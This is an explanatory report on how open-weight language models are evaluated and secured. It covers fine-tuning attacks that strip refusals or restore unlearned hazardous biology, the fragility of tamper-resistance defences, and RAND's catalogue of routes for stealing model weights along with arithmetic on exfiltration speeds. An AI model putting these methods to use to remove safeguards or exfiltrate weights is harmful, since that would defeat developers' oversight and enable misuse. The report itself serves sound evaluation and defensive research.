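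The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model because they lacked the capacity to fine-tune the others. With the same training, DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2 might have matched it. This bias errs on the side of caution for a developer that wants to know how much danger its release adds, but it also means that the study underestimated what people could already do with the other models.

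The small gain in cybersecurity may not hold for other models or other training. The researchers' training set was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. The CyberFactory training, by contrast, roughly doubled Qwen 3.5's score on a different hacking benchmark. Open-weight models have also improved greatly since August 2025. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's cyber ability as level with that of a leading closed model from February 2026, so the gpt-oss results are weak evidence about the worst case for current models.

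Even so, this was a much better basis for deciding whether to publish the model than the usual one. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated harm by counting how often the published version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI removed the refusals before estimating harm, while it could still decide not to publish.

### What tampering adds to prompt tests

Tampering means any change to a model's weights or inner workings that removes safeguards or adds abilities. Many safety tests leave the model unchanged and search for prompts that bring out harmful behaviour, but there are too many possible prompts to try them all. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studies how much more testers find when they also tamper with the model.

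The researchers applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Unlearning is further training meant to erase chosen knowledge, in this case biology with possible harmful uses. The researchers saved versions at several stages and added one that another group had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

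The original model answered 70% of the questions on a hazardous-biology test correctly. After unlearning with the method that best removed the knowledge while preserving other abilities, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give with four options per question. The best prompt attack raised the score to 28%, but the best form of tampering raised it to 66%. A tester who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

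Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers had not seen, on 60 of the 65 models. Testers can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve, but a prompt attack could still exceed that estimate, as the private one did on five models.

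Testing a model by tampering with it is useful for closed models too. Someone may steal their weights, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service. Even if nobody outside can change a model, tampering with it during a test can reveal weaknesses that an unknown prompt might exploit. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack outside those four. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and 0.83 when they included tampering. The improvement was modest, but the tampering attacks also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks, which matters to testers who have only a few days.

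Che and colleagues compare this approach to structural engineering, where engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load. AI testers have less certainty than engineers because they have no agreed unit for measuring the strength of an attack and no way to know which attack is the strongest.

The study has a narrower subject than OpenAI's. It shows how easily people can recover knowledge that a developer has tried to suppress, but not how much new skill they can add to a model. All 65 models came from one model with 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 350 times that size, and a larger model might respond differently to the same treatment.

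### How few models have had such tests

Meta's reported safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, according to Che and colleagues. This omission seems to have remained normal. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without common tests, developers may miss harmful abilities or add superficial safeguards that do well only in the tests that are run.

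RAND reached a similar result with a broader review. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices assume a closed model and so overlook risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation", which has four criteria (PE1 to PE4). They systematically reviewed how developers had evaluated open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Of 37 model families, one met all four criteria and most met none.

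This result describes how developers tested their models, not how dangerous the models were. A small model with little knowledge of biology or hacking may be harmless even if its developer tested it badly. But without adequate testing, outsiders cannot tell such a model from a risky one.

Testing every model to the standard of the gpt-oss study would be too expensive, so developers need a way to match the effort to the risk. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Lahav and colleagues (2026) say the difficulty for regulators is managing risk effectively without holding back innovation. For open weights, it seems reasonable to begin with cheap tests of the published model and reserve worst-case evaluation for models that score anywhere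 near a dangerous level. The cut-off has to be low because fine-tuning may raise a model's score considerably.

#### Tools for testers

Several groups have built software to make tampering tests easier to run and compare. *TamperBench* (2026) collects leading attacks in one program, tries each with a range of settings, and then measures the model's safety and general usefulness. Its creators used it to test 21 open-weight models. An attack that fails with one group of settings may succeed with another, so a tester who tries only one could wrongly conclude that a safeguard is robust.

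Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure a model repeatedly during fine-tuning instead of only before and after. At each point they calculate a score:

tamper resistance = (1 − accuracy on hazardous biology questions) × accuracy on general questions

A model that answers 40% of the hazardous questions and 60% of the general ones correctly scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the share of hazardous questions it gets wrong multiplied by the share of general ones it gets right. The area under the curve of these scores over the course of an attack is the overall score. A model whose safeguards hold for 400 rounds of training and then collapse therefore scores higher than one whose safeguards collapse after 50, although both end in the same state.

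The score is useful for comparing defences but less useful for deciding whether to publish a model, because a model can score high either by resisting fine-tuning or by never having known much biology. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, and used only 100 questions per benchmark to limit costs.

Larger companies have also begun to share test software. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench on December 1, 2026. NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that now belongs to the Linux Foundation. The package combines shared definitions of risk, evaluations, and further training aimed at the weaknesses the evaluations reveal, and anyone can download it from GitHub. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built the risk definitions into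 its public safety index, which covers open-weight and closed models. The index uses both legitimate and harmful requests, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

Common tests of this kind make it easier to compare models, and the further training helps organisations that want a safer model. But that training offers no protection against someone who retrains the model to remove the improvements. To find out what that person could do, a developer would have to evaluate a copy that its own staff had deliberately altered, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

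#### The problem of size

Worst-case evaluation is harder for very large models because the tester needs enough hardware to train the model as well as run it. Kimi K3, released after the period RAND reviewed, is about 23 times the size of gpt-oss-120b, and few universities or nonprofits could afford to repeat OpenAI's study at that scale.

Attackers face the same costs. Tse and colleagues argue that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This is plausible for whoever first modifies a model, but less convincing for later users, who can download the modified version without repeating the training. The compressed version of Kimi K3 that fits on a single machine also suggests that running such a model may not stay expensive for long.

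### The argument from marginal risk

A worst-case evaluation shows how capable a modified model could become, but not whether publishing it would make the world more dangerous, because someone who wants to write malicious software already has search engines, textbooks and other AI models. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Wallace and colleagues call it differential harm and gave it more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could not intervene after publication.

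The argument for judging releases by marginal risk goes as follows:

1. A decision to publish is responsible only for the difference it makes, so the right comparison is between the world with the release and the world without it.
2. In the world without it, people who intend harm still have other models and tools.
3. If the new model is hardly more useful for harm than those alternatives, publishing it adds hardly any harm.
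4. Publishing it also has benefits, for example for research, competition and defence.
5. A developer may therefore publish a model if the added harm is small enough for the benefits to outweigh it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a policy paper from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, develops this approach into a six-part framework. Among other things, an assessor must identify the threat, describe existing defences, work out how much risk the model adds and state what remains uncertain. The paper applies the framework to seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and voice cloning, and finds that existing studies rarely assess marginal risk rigorously. Both claims that open models are dangerous and claims that they add no risk often lacked the comparison needed to support them.

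The premise about alternatives is the easiest to get wrong, because a closed model is only a partial substitute for an open-weight one. Suppose a closed model could complete 40% of some set of harmful tasks, but its filters and account bans limit attackers to 25%. An open-weight model that completes 35% would score lower in a capability test, yet it would increase what attackers can do by ten percentage points. Comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that refuses nothing has this weakness. Few attackers could get that much out of the public o3, so being weaker than o3 does not by itself show that a release adds no risk. The comparison with other open-weight models is fairer, since attackers can download those.

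Test scores also don't measure everything that makes a model useful for harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that two models with equal scores may differ in how often they invent facts and in how easy they are to fine-tune or run. If a new model does the same work on a much cheaper computer, more people can use it, so publishing it could add risk even if it doesn't raise the best available score.

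Many supporters of open models would add that not releasing a model is less safe than it appears. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that outsiders can breach or misuse closed models, that these models can fail in ways nobody outside detects, and that reliance on a few providers creates single points of failure. It also argues that open weights let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Both points support the argument from marginal risk, because the first makes the alternative less secure and the second adds to the benefits of release. The letter compares open models to open-source software, but the two differ once someone finds a flaw. Tse and colleagues note that a fix for an open-weight model works only where people choose to install it, and an attacker has good reason not to.

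### The ratchet

Even if every developer measures marginal risk correctly, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose people who attempt some harmful task with the best open-weight model succeed 20% of the time. Each developer may publish a new model if it raises that rate by less than 5 percentage points. Five successive releases that each add 4 points would all be allowed, and together they would raise the rate to 40%.

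| Release | Success before | Success after | Adds less than 5 points? | Below a limit of 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | 28% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 28% | 32% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 32% | 36% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 36% | 40% | Yes | No |

Every release passes the marginal test, but together they double the success rate from 20% to 40%, an increase nobody would have approved in a single release. The baseline rises because each model becomes part of what "people can already do" when the next developer applies the test. Wallace and colleagues, who relied partly on marginal risk to support the release of gpt-oss, write that developers should also weigh absolute risk, since a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump.

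A defender of the marginal test can answer that each developer added only 4 points, and that it would be strange to blame the third for the first two releases, which it cannot undo. This is correct about the direct effect of each release but leaves out an indirect one. Without the first model, the second would have raised success from 20% to 28%, and an 8-point increase would have failed the test. The first release therefore added 4 points and also allowed the second model to pass. A full comparison of the world with and without the first release would have to count both effects, which is very hard to do in advance because it depends on what other companies will build.

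Keeping the baseline fixed avoids this problem. If every model has to stay within 5 points of the original 20%, the second release fails. But a fixed baseline soon becomes outdated. Once a model with a 28% success rate is public, perhaps because a company in another country published it, banning an equally capable model prevents little harm and loses the benefits that model would have brought.

Measurement error makes it harder to stop small capability gains from adding up across releases. If two models each attempt 100 separate tasks and succeed on around 30%, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take roughly 650 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same tasks. SecureBio's virology test for gpt-oss had 101 questions. With tests of that size, a developer cannot reliably distinguish a 4-point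 gain from an 8-point gain, and a company that wants to publish its model will tend to treat an unclear result as a small gain.

### Adding an absolute limit

The usual reply to the ratchet is to combine the marginal test with an absolute limit, so that nobody may publish a model above a certain level of capability, however little it adds. With a limit of 30%, the third release in the example would fail at 32%, and open-weight models would stay at 28%. An absolute limit also needs less precise comparisons, because testers only need to check whether a model's worst-case score is safely below a fixed figure.

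The two tests conflict once somebody has released a model that exceeds the limit. If a model with a 32% success rate is already public, a second model at 32% adds nothing, yet the limit still forbids it. One solution is to reduce the tolerance to zero above the limit, so a developer may match what is public but not exceed it. This prevents developers who follow the rule from gradually raising the level, but any developer who ignores it can still raise the level for everyone.

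Few people now defend using either test alone. The Stanford paper puts the most weight on marginal risk. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* comes closer to an absolute limit, calling for standards with clear thresholds for open release, along with stronger safeguards and more resilient societies. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider both tests, as do Tse and colleagues. The Tse framework weighs openness against its marginal risks, and also adopts "red lines", which are outcomes it treats as unacceptable, and "yellow lines", which give early warning of them.

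It is significant that Z.ai put its name to that framework, because the company publishes its strongest models. The framework accepts that the same dangerous capability is more likely to lead to misuse in an open-weight model, because the developer has no controls left after release. It concludes that the warning levels in tests before release should be stricter than for closed models, but says that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

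Setting such a threshold is difficult because the harm from a given capability depends on conditions outside the model. Tse and colleagues would consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the result. A model that can exploit a type of software flaw is much less dangerous once most organisations have fixed that flaw. The right limit could therefore rise as defences improve, or fall if a new use for an existing model appears after its release.

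## Safeguards built into the weights

If a developer could permanently remove a dangerous skill from a model, it could publish one that would otherwise exceed an absolute limit. Filters and identity checks are part of the service that hosts the model, so only safeguards built into the weights are included in every copy. An attacker who has a copy can try to remove them.

The most familiar safeguards of this kind are trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement from the open-weight model developer Thinking Machines, therefore rejects them as a durable safeguard. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company trained copies to comply with harmful requests and tested those copies.

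Refusal training is easy to undo because it hardly changes what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact.

Researchers have tried two ways of building safeguards deeper into the weights. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, or train the finished model so that later changes have less effect. Other defences supervise fine-tuning or repair a model afterwards. These can't protect a downloaded model because, as *TamperBench* points out, they work only where a provider controls the fine-tuning.

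### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes an enormous collection of text. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from that collection to test whether the model would still lack this knowledge even after someone tried to teach it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the filtering.

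The full filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a list of biological keywords and passed the documents with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model then read the rest and judged whether they dealt with dangerous topics. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more keywords, which also removed a lot of harmless biology.

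The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, in which a model could not compare the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology with 305 million tokens of relevant text, over up to 10,000 training steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of examples. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles also did not restore the knowledge, whereas it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm and might not notice that they had removed a safeguard.

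The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A person could therefore supply the missing knowledge by connecting a downloaded model to a search engine or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little in such cases, since the person could read the same papers. That is a fair point when the answer is in one paragraph, but less so when someone has to find, understand and combine many papers.

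Casper and colleagues suggest that ignorance might still help because a model that knows no virology may search the field badly, just as human outsiders search a field less well than experts do. As far as they know, nobody has tested this in large models. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the supplied summaries, and it worked alongside filtering. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the information and trained the model further.

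Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. When other groups filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better suited to removing knowledge than tendencies. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and only a small share of documents contain them, but it needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a bad request.

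### The gpt-oss result

OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, with much less success. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused an earlier model's filters for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets by about half. They then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests but was trained without the same cut. Once neither model refused to answer, o4-mini was no better at biology, though it should have been if the cut had worked.

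These findings are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything on the subject, while halving a dataset leaves many documents that contain any widely published fact. Gpt-oss-120b is also about 17 times the size of their models, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data.

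Wallace and colleagues find it encouraging that halving the data made little difference, because this might mean that an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more biology text would not gain much quickly.

Neither study settles whether thorough filtering would work on a leading model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one answered about 50% of a four-option biology test correctly. A more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Developers could help answer the question by publishing how much data they remove and how they check the effect, which Casper and colleagues say they often fail to do.

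### A dispute over the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so other researchers could test the claim of resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, trained the filtered and unfiltered models on biology questions for 293 steps. They repeated the test after making a change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and left its answers the same but affected how quickly it learned.

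| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The filtered model's disadvantage disappeared on the questions it had trained on. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6, and three runs per model are too few to tell whether the remaining gap is real. A similar change to the model trained on unfiltered data made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

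Rosati and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument that what a model knows at release is separate from how fast it can learn. They construct an artificial model that holds no information about a task yet learns it in a single step. Showing that a model knows nothing about a task therefore does not prove that it will resist retraining.

Their experiment covers much less training than the 10,000 steps in the original study, so it does not show that the filtered models would have failed there, but it weakens the explanation that missing knowledge alone made them slow to learn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which appeared two months earlier, cites the tenfold advantage of filtering and does not mention this challenge. The finding that filtered models initially lack the removed knowledge still stands, and this helps against anyone who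 neither retrains the model nor supplies the missing information.

### Training a finished model to resist change

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, but a developer can apply tamper-resistant training to a finished model. In the best-known method, TAR, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that each attack achieves less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and presented it as the first method to hold up under rigorous attack. Another method, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise so that an attacker has less to recover.

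Both methods did well in their developers' tests. The TAR paper covers 28 attacks and claims resistance for up to 5,000 training steps. The RepNoise paper reports that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests on the protected models that the defences' inventors had published. They kept almost everything the same but ran each attack five times with different random seeds. Both defences failed in some runs. In two of the RepNoise tests, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the most harmful result, so a defence that holds on average may offer little protection.

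*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a later comparison of RepNoise with a newer defence called BECON, shows how misleading a single run can be. It scores each defence on harmful answers after the same attack, and lower scores are better.

| Defence | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

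Judged on the first run alone, RepNoise would look more than three times as good as BECON. Their averages over three runs are almost equal, but BECON gives developers more predictable results.

Qi and colleagues warn that flawed tests can give policymakers a false sense of security. Their study covered only two defences, but wider reviews support their warning. Casper and colleagues found that outside testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, even for methods designed to withstand it. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to 10,000 steps, but this does not contradict Casper and colleagues' finding, because the models' creators ran that test themselves.

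The TamperBench testers also found at least one effective attack on each of 21 models, including the five with added defences. After the worst attack, each model scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 means fully harmful answers, and lost at most a tenth of its score on a general test. Tse and colleagues write that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user could make.

Some safeguards fail even if nobody retrains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports tests on three small models, including one trained for safety from the start and one with a safeguard designed to make harmful retraining self-defeating. All the attacks left the weights unchanged and required fewer resources than fine-tuning, yet harmful answers rose substantially. A developer who measures resistance only in training steps would miss this weakness. However, the tests concerned the models' willingness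 to answer, and an attack that only removes refusals cannot give a model knowledge it never had.

### Cyber skills

Most of the evidence for filtering comes from biology, where dangerous knowledge may be unusually easy to separate. Thinking Machines suggests that much of this knowledge consists of specific details, such as laboratory protocols and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents and would struggle to work out by reasoning. Hacking relies more on skills that a model also needs for ordinary programming. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand how an attacker could use it, and often tests the repair with an input that triggers the flaw, so text that explains an attack often also teaches people how to prevent it.

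This leaves a developer with little it can safely remove from the training data. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far shows that filtering works for entire fields of science or engineering but not for narrow topics. A filter that removed all of cybersecurity would produce a model that writes less secure software and cannot help defenders. A narrow filter, such as one that removed only malicious programs, would leave the general skill in place. Casper and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved. The gpt-oss study gives some reason for pessimism, because most of that model's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Ordinary progress in planning and programming would probably reduce those failures, regardless of what the training data contained about attacks.

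Resistance to fine-tuning has a similar drawback. According to Thinking Machines, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. A model that resisted all security training would have been much less useful to them. A safeguard would have to distinguish their training from an attacker's, even though both might use the same exercises.

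Training material may also be easier for attackers to obtain in cybersecurity than in biology, because a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works, while checking a biological procedure requires a laboratory. The CyberFactory training nearly doubled Qwen 3.5's score on a hacking benchmark, which suggests how much a model can gain from such material. There is little independent evidence on tamper resistance in cybersecurity. TAR was also meant to suppress knowledge of cyberattacks, but Qi and colleagues tested only the biology version.

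### Resistance as a cost

Since enough training can undo any safeguard, claiming that a model "resists tampering" means little without stating what resources an attacker would need to overcome the safeguard. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, but doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe.

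Training steps are a poor unit for such a rating because their size varies. With 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, so the same attack can sound small or large. Money, time and data are more useful measures, and O'Brien and colleagues give enough detail to estimate them for their attack:

- **Time:** The training took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours.
- **Computing:** At the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack charged for older H100s, this comes to $68. At twice that price, it is $136.
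- **Data:** The biology texts came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think that suitable training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert work.

Computing power is almost no obstacle for a model of this size, though it would cost more for a larger one. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. The protection depends mostly on how hard good data is to obtain, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is a serious barrier. It would be a weak one wherever someone has already published a suitable dataset.

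Any such estimate is also only an upper bound on the cost of an attack, because someone may find a cheaper method than the testers did. A cost of $50,000 could deter a curious amateur but not the attacker in the gpt-oss study, who had millions of dollars to spend on computing.

The comparison with safes fails in one respect. Every burglar has to spend the 15 minutes on every safe, but once someone breaks a model's safeguards and publishes the altered weights, others can use them without repeating the work.

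## Protecting weights that are still private

Safeguards built into a model's weights do not yet stop a determined attacker, so a developer that wants to control a dangerous model has to keep its weights private. Protecting the weights, known as weight security, lets the developer keep using every control that depends on managing access to the model, from filtering requests to withdrawing the model.

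Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months on cyber tasks, so keeping a leading model's weights private may delay public access to its hacking capabilities by about that long. Someone who stole the weights could use those capabilities without waiting. Once other developers publish equally capable models, protecting the old weights matters less, though by then the developer will usually have newer ones to protect.

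Much of the discussion uses terms that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND concentrates on the weights because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research. A thief also needs the network's layout, but that is much less information, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. The weights are easier to guard than the layout because they are large and most employees can do their work without reading them directly.

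RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers identified 38 routes for attacks on model weights, in nine groups. They interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, and searched for real attacks of each kind.

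| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a software flaw that the vendor does not know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | Hiding a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | Sending a prompt that makes the server run code |
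| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up electromagnetic signals from a computer |
| Physical access | Planting a device in an office |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with equipment that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee, or training an agent to apply for a job |

Some of these routes are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Recruiters can also hide that they work for a foreign state, which can make employees easier to recruit. For example, an employee who thinks AI progress is too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down.

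Strong protection against one group of attacks does not make up for weak protection against another. If an attacker can try ten independent routes and the developer has a 95% chance of blocking each one, the chance of blocking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

The experts also estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged eight of the routes likely to be infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence operations and what states can do. RAND suspects its estimates are too low, since many state operations stay secret for years.

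### Five security levels

RAND's five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access according to role |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage, tracking of copies, outside security tests |
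| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, narrow interfaces, approval by two people, an insider-risk programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computation |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, security ahead of availability |

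RAND intended the levels as a guide to how much protection a set of measures is likely to provide, not as a standard for certifying companies. Company policies and some regulations now call for stronger protection when models reach certain capability thresholds, and companies and regulators can use the levels to specify how strong that protection should be.

The step from SL2 to SL3 is important because SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upwards, RAND also recommends independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, with two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers were fully independent and an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 100 at SL3, 1 in 10,000 at SL4 and 1 in 100 million at SL5.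 Real layers often share staff, suppliers or software, so the true protection is weaker than in this calculation.

### Copies, interfaces and people

A developer can protect its weights more thoroughly if it keeps fewer copies. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to other servers inside the company if the security rules apply to every copy. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make their own copies.

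These protections are harder to apply when a cloud company hosts the weights. At SL3, a machine that stores the weights must not run other organisations' programs. At SL4, the hardware needs at least its own room, which RAND suspects standard cloud services cannot provide. A later RAND list of basic controls recommends regular backups, which protect the developer against losing the model but give thieves more copies to target. It also recommends digital signatures and checksums (short codes calculated from a file) so that staff can detect unauthorised changes to the weights.

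Most people who use a model never need to see its weights. Customers only need to send and receive text, and even researchers who train the model further can often work through a narrow interface, a program that performs only a few approved operations. This interface needs careful design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time could let a thief reassemble the model by calling it billions of times.

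For research that requires more freedom, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code they like on a server that can send out very little data, or in a room without network connections where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage. At SL3, it suggests letting at most 100 people use the limited-output server, 50 use the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others thought so large a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

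Two-person approval makes it harder for a single employee, or a hacker using that employee's account, to steal the model. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, before a change to the interface takes effect. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose a change on one, approve it on the other and finish overnight.

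An insider-risk programme combines background checks, monitoring and training. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. It cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues can therefore give useful warnings if they know what to report and to whom. Screening is less useful against someone who passes every check and later gives in to threats against their family.

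### Encrypted computation

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An attacker who controls the computer at that moment can read them from memory. Confidential computing tries to close this gap with a protected area inside the chip that even the machine's operator cannot read. For model weights, RAND describes the following process:

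1. The protected area generates an encryption key and never releases it.
2. The developer stores the weights in a form that only this key can decrypt.
3. The protected area accepts only programs that the developer has audited and signed.
4. Such a program decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only its answer.

Confidential computing would be especially useful when a developer's model runs on someone else's machines, because the host would not need to see the weights. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement, but in 2024 it was not yet ready for large-scale use.

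*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained two years later. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied partly on protection in a separate processor, and manufacturers' security guarantees did not cover physical attacks. An attacker might also combine signed programs, finding a sequence of permitted operations that reveals the weights even though each operation is safe alone.

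### Limits on outgoing data

A model's size makes theft slower if the developer restricts how fast data can leave. For a 1-terabyte model behind a limit of 1 megabyte per second:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That gives the security team more than a week to notice. But a thief may not need all the data. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief who has gained control of the server could compress the weights to 4 bits each and take them in about 2.9 days, with some loss of accuracy. Part of a model may also be useful without the rest. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which cuts the original time to about 28 hours, short enough to finish over a weekend while the staff are away.

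RAND's suggested limits are much stricter. At SL3, certain research interfaces may release less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, all connections together may release about 5% per year, and hardware has to enforce the limit so that a hacker cannot switch it off with software. For a 1-terabyte model, the limits work out as follows:

| Limit | Speed | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take a tenth of it |
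|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 5% per year (SL4) | 1.6 kilobytes per second | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% per year (SL3, some interfaces) | 0.3 kilobytes per second | 100 years | 10 years |

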